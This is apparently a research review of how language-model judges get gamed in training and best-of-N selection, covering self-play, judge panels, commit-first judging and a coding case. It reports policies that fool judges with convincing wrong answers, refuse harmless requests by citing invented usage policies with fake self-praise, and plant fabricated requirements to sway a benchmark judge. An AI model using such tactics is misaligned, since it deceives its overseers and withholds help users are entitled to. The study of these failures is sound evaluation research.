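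Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low. Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems when it can work through them first, but Zhou turned off its thinking mode and made it reply in a fixed data format that put the final answer before the working. The model therefore probably had to give an answer before calculating anything. This left the policy with many wrong answers to make more convincing and little chance of earning reward by solving more problems.

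### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

The effect of low accuracy follows from some simple algebra. Let A be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − FNR of the right answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = A × (1 − FNR) + (1 − A) × FPR.

Subtracting A from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

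pass rate − A = (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, which makes FPR 1 and FNR 0. It then equals 1 − A.

In one of the three runs, the judge ended with a false-positive rate of 0.906 and a true-positive rate of 0.965. With A at 0.20, the pass rate is 0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906, or about 0.92, and the gap is about 0.72. The true-positive rate was already 0.964 before training, so almost all of the rise in the pass rate came from wrong answers.

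How close training came to the limit of 1 − A is more informative than the limit itself, which exists only because a pass rate can't exceed 1.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
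| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

With reasoning on, the gap was small because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. It still accepted 54% of them after training.

The large gap therefore applies to policies that fail most of their tasks. Every model mostly fails at some tasks, often the ones developers most want it to improve on. But a policy won't necessarily fail most of a hard benchmark. On the harder problems in MATH, Qwen3-4B was right 64% of the time when it could reason, and the gap before any training was only 0.09.

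Low accuracy did not always lead to gaming. Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma-3-12B, which was right about 24% of the time, as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose from 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, with no change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B was also gamed less than Qwen3-4B when it judged itself, probably because it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, which left few judging errors for training to reinforce.

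A model can also learn from judging itself if it is allowed to reason. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on the same arithmetic dataset, letting it write out its solutions. The reward depended on the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when they trained it on the known answers. Accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising, but only after they continued training far beyond that point. By then the solutions contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

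Reasoning is a plausible explanation for the contrast, but it may not be the only one, because the two experiments also used different training methods and different versions of the model. A policy that can earn reward by solving problems may learn to do that first and to persuade later, whereas Zhou's policy had few ways to earn reward other than persuasion from the start.

### Larger judges on the same answers

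Zhou next gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from one run to judges that had not been used to train it. The table also includes Wang's fooled fraction. The panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma accepted an answer only if all three models did.

| Judge | FPR before self-play | FPR after | Fooled fraction | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.73 | 97% |
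| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.60 | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.46 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.17 | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Three-family panel | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.20 | 64% |

Within the Qwen family, the larger judges were harder to fool, which contradicts the hypothesis if "stronger" means larger. The 4-billion-parameter judge is not a fair comparison, because the policy had trained against only that judge. But the judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate at first, and by the end the larger one's rate was 7 points lower. The larger judge still accepted 77% of wrong answers, too many to be of much use.

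Across model families, a judge's size did not predict how often it accepted wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B accepted more wrong answers than any other judge. Llama seems the most resistant, but after self-play it also rejected 35% of the right answers. It accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 16 points for Qwen3-14B.

Larger models were not much safer when they judged their own training. Zhou ran the self-play with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the final gaps were 0.64, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.53. The largest model's gap was smaller because it got more answers right. Its gap was still 87% of the maximum its accuracy allowed, the same share as for the 4-billion-parameter model and more than the smallest model's 76%. Of the three judges that Zhou tested on answers from before and after training, the untrained 8-billion-parameter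 model was the strictest on the earlier answers and the most often fooled by the later ones, with its false-positive rate rising from 0.44 to 0.93. The policy grew along with the judge in these runs, so the effect of a stronger judge can't be separated from the effect of a larger policy.

On a fixed set of answers, a recent frontier judge did much better than small open ones, except on answers from one system. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, collected 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell measurements and computed the correct values from a database. Given only the question and the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers, Qwen3-14B 45.7% and Qwen3-8B 58.0%. But one of the six systems that wrote the answers could query the database, and Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers,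 compared with 53.9% for Qwen3-14B. Nobody had optimised these answers to please a judge. Opus might accept far more than 11.1% of the wrong answers from a policy that learned to write like that system.

### What made the answers convincing

After self-play, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were neatly structured but arithmetically wrong, and they were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before, so the policy did not succeed by writing longer answers. This counts against format preference as the explanation, as did the errors of Wang's policies. It isn't a strong test, though, because the required data format left the policy little room for headings or bullet points.

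In the Gemma runs where gaming occurred, answers got longer instead of shorter, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. A developer watching for longer answers would have noticed the gaming in Gemma but not in Qwen.

The tactics that persuaded the original judge also persuaded judges from other companies. Zhou had an ordinary Qwen3-4B judge grade wrong answers from two of the gamed Gemma runs and one that was not gamed. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% on the gamed runs, but fell to 31% on the other. The gamed policies had evidently learned something more general than how to exploit one judge's quirks.

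### Why judges on a panel share blind spots

A panel of judges is a good remedy if the judges err for different reasons, since an answer that fools one may then not fool the next. Zhou argues that judges without a reference answer err for the same reason, because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks.

Suppose that half of all wrong answers look plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were fully independent, all three would accept 0.5³, or 12.5%, of wrong answers. But if their errors are independent only within each group, all three accept 0.9³ of the plausible answers and 0.1³ of the others, or 36.5% overall. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three judges accept 72.9%. A majority vote accepts 97.2%, which is worse than a single judge's 90%.

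Zhou proves a general version of this for every voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. If an answer is plausible enough that each judge is almost certain to accept it, the panel is almost certain to accept it too. A panel can avoid this only if at least one judge responds to something other than plausibility.

The judges tended to accept the same wrong answers even before self-play. The real panel accepted 43.8% of wrong answers then, but would have accepted only about 24% (0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764) if the judges' errors had been independent. After self-play it accepted 55.2%, compared with 47% for independent errors. Training therefore made the panel accept more wrong answers mostly by raising each judge's false-positive rate, rather than by making their errors more alike.

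When Zhou trained the policy against the panel's verdicts, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%, a larger rise than when the policy had trained against Qwen3-4B alone. Training against three judges at once seems to have taught the policy errors that convince judges in general, as training against better judges may have done in Wang's experiment. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four judges and saw the same late collapse as with one. Showing the judge the correct answer for just 1% of the practice questions largely prevented the collapse.

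Stronger judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and measured ρ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. They then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five small open models, each run with two prompts, gave ten verdicts with a correlation (ρ) of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

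The frontier panel was still the most accurate panel that Hossain and colleagues tested on these pairs. Its majority vote was right 93% of the time, but agreement among its members added little to a single member's verdict. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which would make up a larger share of the measured errors for judges that make few of their own.

A trusted reference lets judges base their verdicts on something other than plausibility. In *JuryProbe* (2026), three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of one set of false claims without references and none of them with references.

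### Making the judge answer first

When no reference exists, the judge can produce a substitute by solving the problem, but telling it to do so is not enough. Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself and to reject the candidate if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which the candidate's answer influences the judge's own.

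Commit-first judging tries to prevent anchoring by changing the procedure:

1. The judge reads the question, with the candidate still in view.
2. It works out the problem and writes "My answer:" followed by its result.
3. It compares that result, which it can no longer change, with the candidate's final answer.
4. It accepts the candidate only if the two match.

This cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, or roughly one wrong answer accepted in a test of 128 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the rate was 3.5%. Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had answered the question worked equally well. On all 1,319 test questions, Qwen3-4B then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

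Part of the improvement may come from having more room to reason. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems blind in the Gemma experiment could write up to 2,048 with reasoning turned on. Either way, the procedure mattered far more than the judge's size. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from the two gamed Gemma runs as an ordinary judge, but at most 1% when it solved the problem first.

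*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language-model judges, found that GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions. When GPT-4 was told to solve the question first with the answers in view, it still made this error in 6 trials, often because it had copied the candidate's mistake. When it wrote its own answer separately and was then given that answer as a reference, the number fell to 3.

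### Why a better solver is a safer judge

A judge that accepts only matching answers has a limit on its false-positive rate. If the candidate is wrong and the judge's answer matches it, the judge's answer must be wrong as well. So

FPR ≤ 1 − c,

where c is the judge's accuracy at solving the problems that the candidate got wrong.

Those problems are likely to be harder than average, so the judge's accuracy on a whole test can make the limit look lower than it is. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the test questions, and the candidates were wrong on about 80% of them. Even if all the judge's errors were on that 80%, the limit would be 0.07/0.80, or about 9%. The 71.9% that Zhou measured with the ordinary instruction to solve the problem is far higher, so the judge was not comparing the candidate with an answer it had reached independently.

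The actual rate is often well below the limit, because the judge has to make the same mistake as the candidate. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, work this out for questions with k possible answers. If the judge's errors are independent of the candidate's and spread evenly over the wrong answers, then

FPR = (1 − c)/(k − 1).

A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions would accept 10% of wrong answers, compared with a limit of 30%. It would also accept only 70% of right answers, since it rejects any right answer that differs from its own. A better solver would therefore accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer right ones.

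When the judge and policy make the same errors, the false-positive rate rises back towards the limit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge's answers as the answer key and found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. Commit-first judging is therefore a poor way to supervise a policy that has become more accurate than its judge.

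Under this procedure, a judge that is better at the task is harder to game. That contradicts the hypothesis if "stronger" means more accurate as a judge, since Tan and colleagues found that models judged problems about as accurately as they solved them. This isn't direct evidence about larger models or commercial ones, except where they are also better at solving the problems.

A judge that uses the ordinary procedure can be good at the task and still be fooled. Chen and colleagues suggest that every judge without a reference in effect solves the question and compares answers. Some of their results fit this. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of a set of five-option research mathematics questions, little better than guessing, and its scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. But Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of Zhou's questions and still accepted 91% of the wrong answers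 after self-play. Being able to solve a problem therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for judging it without a reference.

If the judge can't solve the problem, writing its own answer first helps little. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on the others. Supplying its own answer as a reference raised the lower figure only to 0.24, but a reference written by a human expert raised it to 0.67. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found on a coding task that writing an answer first can make judging worse when that answer is wrong.

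Zhou also repeated the self-play with a reward based on the judge's blind solutions. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the policy had not learned to game it. However, the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed essentially flat. The method also needs final answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

### Best-of-N selection in code and competition mathematics

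The same inflation appeared when Zhou selected answers instead of training on them, this time with a policy that could reason at length. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and judged them itself. Zhou then ran hidden tests on the programs. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the share that passed the tests. With the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

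Larger judges reduced the gap on these programs to 38 points for Qwen3-8B and 52 for Gemma-3-12B. Prompt wording could matter much more. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate was 11 points below the true rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a lenient one.

Ministral-3-8B wrote and judged 16 answers to each of the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME 2024. The gap for the answers it judged best was 35 points, but this figure is rough because nearly a third of its answers had no readable final result. Among complete and readable answers, the gap was 14 points before any selection.

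Zhou tested commit-first judging only on the code. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge couldn't require an exact match. Instead it sketched its own algorithm before scoring the candidate, so the limit of 1 − c does not strictly apply.

Committing first reduced the gap for the 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23. For the 1.7-billion judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it raised the gap from 59 points to 64. When they committed first, the 4-billion judge had a gap of 31 points and the 14-billion judge had a gap of 23, the same as the 8-billion judge. Requiring a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch produced similar results, with gaps of 66, 23 and 20 points for the judges with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

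## A coding task where the frontier judge was fooled and the smaller one was not

Gozel tested commit-first judging with much more capable models than Zhou's and found that the frontier judge was far easier to game than a smaller one on a short Python exercise in merging intervals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave high scores to 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another, and all of the high-scoring programs were faulty. In a run with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much cheaper model from the same family, only 4 of 96 programs were both faulty and highly scored.

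### Selecting programs with tests and a judge

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the programs, and a search selected among them without training Sonnet. Half of each program's score came from visible tests, which ran it on known inputs. The other half came from the judge, which read the program without seeing a correct solution. A program counted as diverged if the judge scored it at least 0.8 out of 1 but it failed the hidden tests, which did not count toward its score.

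The judge supplies only half the score, but once every candidate passes the visible tests, they all get the same half from those tests, and the judge's score alone determines which ones survive. Suppose a faulty program passes the visible tests and gets 1 from the judge, for a total of 1. A correct program also passes, but the judge wrongly marks its logic as an error and gives it 0.4, for a total of 0.7, so the search keeps the faulty program.

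### The bug that the judge praised

Merging intervals means joining those that overlap, so (1, 5) and (3, 8) become (1, 8). The faulty programs failed on inputs such as [(1, 2), (3, 4)]. These intervals don't overlap, but no whole number lies between them, so whether to join them into (1, 4) depends on how the task defines an interval. Programs usually handle this with a one-line comparison. If the program joins two intervals whenever the second starts no later than the first ends, it keeps this pair apart, because 3 is greater than 2. If it adds 1 to the end of the first interval before comparing, it joins them. The faulty programs passed every visible test, so those tests evidently didn't cover this case.

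Opus cited the faulty line in its explanation as a reason for full marks. It was wrong about what the line should do, so a closer reading of the program would not have helped.

Code judges often miss boundary mistakes like this one. *DevBench* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with those of human graders on 450 pieces of generated code. The judge scored 31 of them much too high. Of these, 19 looked plausible but had a subtle logical error, such as an off-by-one boundary.

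Gozel then asked each judge to solve the interval task itself. Opus succeeded in one of three attempts and Haiku in all three. The reversal therefore likely occurred because Opus shared a misconception with Sonnet, which had written the programs, while Haiku did not.

This result supports the prediction that stronger judges are easier to game if "stronger" means the more expensive model in a family. It doesn't support the proposed mechanism, because Opus praised the program's logic, not its presentation. If "stronger" means more accurate on the task, Haiku was the stronger judge, and the result agrees with Zhou's finding that better solvers are safer judges.

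The counts don't show how much of this was gaming in the strict sense. Sonnet may have written the faulty version from the start, in which case Opus's scores merely failed to steer the search away from it. Haiku's low scores for the same mistake would have pushed the search towards other programs.

### Asking the judge to solve the task first

A judge's success at solving a task gives some warning of how it will judge. Chen and colleagues put this into a formula for judges without a reference answer. Let c be the share of questions that the judge solves, and let ρ be the chance that it reaches the same wrong answer as a wrong candidate. If the judge accepts whatever matches its own answer, it accepts right answers at rate c and wrong ones at rate ρ, so

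AUC = ½(1 + c − ρ).

The judge does better than guessing only if c is greater than ρ. For Opus on the interval task, c was about 1/3. If all its failures involved the same mistake as the candidates, ρ was about 2/3 and the AUC was 0.33, so the judge would have scored faulty programs higher than correct ones on average. For Haiku, c was 1 and ρ was 0, so the AUC was 1.

The formula also shows why a shared misconception is worse than incompetence. A judge that solved the task only a third of the time but failed differently each time would rarely agree with the faulty programs. Its ρ would be close to 0 and its AUC about 0.67. It would also reject many correct programs, but a search couldn't exploit it by repeating one mistake.

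The formula fits Gozel's experiment only roughly, because it assumes that each question has a single right answer, and many different programs can be correct. It also predicts that Opus would accept about two thirds of the faulty programs, but Opus accepted at least 94%. Three attempts are too few to measure c well. Seeing a program that contained the mistake may also have made Opus more likely to make it, which is the anchoring that Zhou described.

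A judge's general ability is a poor substitute for this test, because c can vary enormously between tasks. One of the judges that Chen and colleagues tested, the open model DeepSeek-V4-flash, solved 73% of a set of graduate science questions and 8% of a set of research mathematics questions. Its AUC as a judge was 0.76 on the science questions and 0.31 on the mathematics. (The 8% may understate its ability, since it ran out of space on three quarters of the mathematics questions.)

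A test that ignored unfinished attempts would make a judge look safer than it is, because models tend not to finish the questions they can't solve. Claude Sonnet, for example, solved 84% of the science questions it finished but only 63% of all the science questions.

The better solver also isn't always the better judge. Haiku solved 63% of the factual questions and Sonnet 57%, but Sonnet was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.735 against 0.634). These AUCs compare only answers to the same question, so the judges couldn't score well by recognising which questions were easy.

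Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial in which a judge decided which changes to an agent's written instructions to keep. Two judges whose AUC was not clearly above chance had false-acceptance rates of 33% and 50%. A judge with an AUC of 0.735 accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected so many useful ones that the final instructions did no better than those produced by random decisions.

### When the judge commits to a wrong answer

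Gozel repeated the interval task with Opus as a commit-first judge, which had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate. The number of diverged candidates fell from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs.

This is surprising if Opus could solve the task only one time in three, since a judge that commits to a wrong solution should keep accepting the same bug. The solving test may have understated Opus's ability, because a judge that solves the task two thirds of the time would still succeed at most once in three attempts 26% of the time. It's harder to tell because Gozel didn't record the judge's own answers in the earliest commit-first runs.

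On a second task, commit-first judging made things worse. Two runs with the ordinary judge had produced 37 and 41 diverged candidates, and two with the commit-first judge produced 50 and 75. The commit-first judge's own answer was wrong, so programs that shared its mistake scored well. Selection can spread such a mistake through the whole population, and in one of the two commit-first runs the programs did settle on the judge's wrong answer.

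*More Convincing, Not More Correct* had already reported a milder failure of this kind on code, with a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters. Gozel's result shows that the failure is not limited to small judges, since a frontier judge can fail in the same way on a task it gets wrong. Zhou's limit on the false-positive rate, 1 − c, gives no protection on such a task, because it approaches 1 as c approaches 0.

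On the other two tasks, the judging method made no difference because Sonnet solved them, leaving no faulty programs for the judge to accept.

Judges can pass on systematic errors through training as well as selection. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Several judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Only twelve of the 750 training questions asked for such a capital and got a correct answer from the model. To isolate the effect of these twelve, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those twelve by hand. Switching them from acceptance to rejection raised the share of such capitals that a Llama model refused to name on new questions from 5% to 90%.

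Scattered errors did much less harm. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to a single question, the model memorised that answer, but its answers to other questions hardly changed. This fits Chen and colleagues' formula, in which errors that follow a pattern do more damage than those that don't. However, Yue and Vance studied a judge that wrongly rejected right answers, whereas Opus wrongly accepted faulty ones.

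### How much weight the reversal can bear

The gap between 90 or more diverged candidates and 4 is very large, but it comes from three runs on one small task, and Gozel used Haiku as the judge in only one of them. The 96 candidates in a run are not independent, because one model wrote them all and the search kept building on the same successful programs. Some arms of the experiment also used different sampling settings, so the judge's size was not the only difference.

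The evidence for why the frontier judge was fooled is even weaker. Haiku solved the interval task in all three of its attempts, and the frontier judge solved it in one of three. If they were equally good at the task, Haiku would get three of the four successes 20% of the time by chance. The frontier judge's explanation praised the faulty line, which is better evidence of a misconception than the solving rates are.

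The hidden tests could be at fault too, since the right treatment of (1, 2) and (3, 4) depends on how one reads the task. Gozel compared the thirteen hidden checks with the task descriptions and found that two had no basis in them. Gozel published the results with and without those two checks, along with the hidden tests and the run records. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, so it helps that others can recompute the scores.

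Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison, either with the same two judges or with their newer versions. This single comparison shows that a smaller judge can be harder to game than a frontier one, but not how often that happens.

### Whether larger judges share more of the writer's errors

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest evidence of a similar pattern. It tested 21 open models from four families as judges on nine benchmarks, from school arithmetic to Sudoku, without reference answers. Judges that were better at solving the problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Larger judges often had higher false-positive rates too, though not consistently, but they were more accurate overall because they rejected fewer right answers.

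Sonnet, Opus and Haiku all belong to the Claude family, so Gozel's reversal could be a case of this pattern. A judge from another company might have caught the bug, but Gozel didn't test one.

Lu and colleagues also found that newer models check their own work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This may explain why a capable judge adds little when it judges models from its own family. The model that wrote the answer has already removed the mistakes it can spot, and a similar model is likely to miss the rest.

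Capable models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' errors overlapped more as the models became more capable, and that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies shared many errors, but the average correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to a panel of six frontier ones therefore doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small judges averaged just 66%. A weaker judge can catch an error that several frontier judges miss, as Haiku did, but it also makes many errors of its own.

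Paying for a better model doesn't necessarily remove the errors that judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 high-confidence errors that the decision model Jev made when grading against written criteria. Three language-model judges each repeated 80 or 81 of them, and the pattern persisted with each company's more expensive model. In some cases, the human graders may have departed from the written criteria, which would make any model that followed the criteria look wrong.

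Other comparisons conflict with Gozel's. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), Haiku 4.5 was more lenient than Sonnet 5 when checking 600 question-and-answer pairs. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 69% of Haiku 4.5's errors and 12.5% of Sonnet 5's. These shares show which way each judge's errors lean, not how often it is fooled.

Judge size also had no consistent effect on code in Zhou's experiments. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the programs, with no optimisation against any judge. Gemma-3-12B accepted 60% of the incorrect programs, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45%, and Qwen3-8B accepted 26%. The larger Qwen judge was therefore safer than the smaller one, even though it was judging its own family's work.

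Larger judges may be better at ignoring presentation and still share a writer's misconceptions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) inserted misleading features into answers and found that, among judges that write out their verdicts, these features swayed the larger ones less. This robustness would not have helped Opus with the interval task, where the programs' only misleading feature was the bug.

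A judge that can see the correct answer has much less room to apply its own misconceptions. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 graded answers to human-written puzzles with the solutions in view, and agreed with the newer Opus 5.5 on 96.4% of verdicts and with GPT-5.6 Sol on 95.3%. None of the three favoured its own family. Earlier, when the judges had only fragments of the solutions, Opus 4.8 scored Claude models 1.4 points too generously relative to the other judges.

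## Judges that reason before they score, in open-ended training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for gaming on open-ended tasks. These tasks have no answer key, so the researchers used a larger language model's scores as the standard of quality. By that standard, policies gamed every judge that scored without reasoning first, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to improve enormously. But the researchers read the answers of one of these policies and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests and justify the refusals with rules it had made up.

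### A larger model as the standard of quality

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, is an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. Liu and colleagues called it the gold judge and treated its 0-to-9 scores as the true quality of an answer, much as Gao and colleagues had done with a reward model's scores.

Human ratings would be a more convincing standard, but training the judges took about 164,000 scored examples, and every training run then needed many more scores. Also, if one group of people trained a judge and another rated the policy, a gap between their scores could simply reflect different tastes. Here the same gold judge Scored the judges' training examples and evaluated the policies, so a gap means that the judges learned its scoring imperfectly.

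The experiment had four stages:

1. The gold judge scored existing answers to a wide range of user requests.
2. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score alone. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.
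3. They trained three small policies against these judges with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge both scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

In the reinforcement learning of stage 2, a reasoning judge that predicted ŝ when the gold judge had given s received a reward of

1 − (ŝ − s)²/81.

The penalty was therefore about 0.01 for an error of one point and 0.11 for an error of three points. This step mainly taught the judges to end with a correctly formatted verdict, reducing malformed verdicts from 5–10% to under 1%.

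In stage 3, a policy's reward was the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If the judge gave a 7 a probability of 0.6 and an 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward was 7.4. A policy could therefore earn more reward from a small change in these probabilities, even when the most likely score stayed the same.

### Judges that scored immediately

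Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from them. The gold judge's scores for the policies rose at first and then fell, whatever the size of the judge used in training. A larger training judge generally delayed the fall, and the policy reached a higher peak first. If "stronger" means larger, this contradicts the hypothesis that stronger judges are easier to game, but a larger judge only postponed the gaming. Penalising the policy for drifting from its original behaviour didn't prevent it either.

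The judges seemed very good before they were used in training. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 100 when agreement is perfect. Training the 14-billion-parameter judge on the gold judge's scores raised its alpha from 41.7 to 87.8. The 87.8 was measured on answers that had not been optimised to score well with the judge.

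### Judges that reasoned first

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies again got almost the highest possible scores from the training judge, but this time the gold judge's scores kept rising too. They rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold judge's scores still fell late in training, but they peaked higher and fell less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

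By these scores alone, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring was much better for training than a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't, even though the smaller judge agreed slightly less with the gold judge on ordinary answers (85.9 against 87.8).

The sudden improvement came from gaming the judge. Liu and colleagues read over 100 answers from the Llama-3.1 8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them used the same strategy. The model refused the request, citing a usage policy whose text it had invented to forbid that request. It then added a favourable assessment of its own answer, formatted as though the answer had ended and someone else were commenting. When one user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real, reasoned that refusing was therefore correct, and gave the refusal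 a 9.

The gold judge's instructions already required it to look for answers crafted to get a high score and to treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, adding rules against this particular strategy, but the strategy still worked.

The policy probably took so long to find the strategy because it rarely wrote anything similar at first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports that policies collected 234 to 804 rewards for a bad pattern before they began to exploit it, and that the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's initial exposure. *Checking the Checkers* mentions another experiment, in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six and never exploited the other two. Nobody has counted how often Liu's policies wrote self-justifying refusals early in training, so the explanation remains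 a guess, but it suggests that a short training run could make a judge look safer than it is.

### The same policy on a public benchmark

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. It has 250 creative writing requests and 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming and mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested the policy described above and another Llama-3.1 8B policy, trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. The table gives each system's score, which is roughly its win rate against the baseline.

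| System | Creative writing | Difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.5% | 9.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 thus scored close to o3, then one of the best models available, and well above the judge itself. The pairwise policy had learned a different strategy, which was to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark the other answer down for ignoring them. Training this policy took about six times as long, because the judge had to compare each of the policy's eight answers with the other seven.

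Format preference explains little of this. The scores in the table include the benchmark's correction for style features such as length and markdown. Without the correction, the pairwise policy would have scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so style may have helped it somewhat, but the pointwise policy would have scored lower than it did (85.6% and 34.4%). GPT-4.1 was misled mostly by false information about what the user wanted or what the rules allowed.

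How widely these strategies work is uncertain. The policies that started from Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. OpenAI released both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 in 2025, and Liu and colleagues did not try the benchmark's other standard judge, Gemini 2.5. Subramanian found that text addressed to the judge reversed few correct verdicts by newer commercial models, but that text had not come from a thousand steps of training against a judge.

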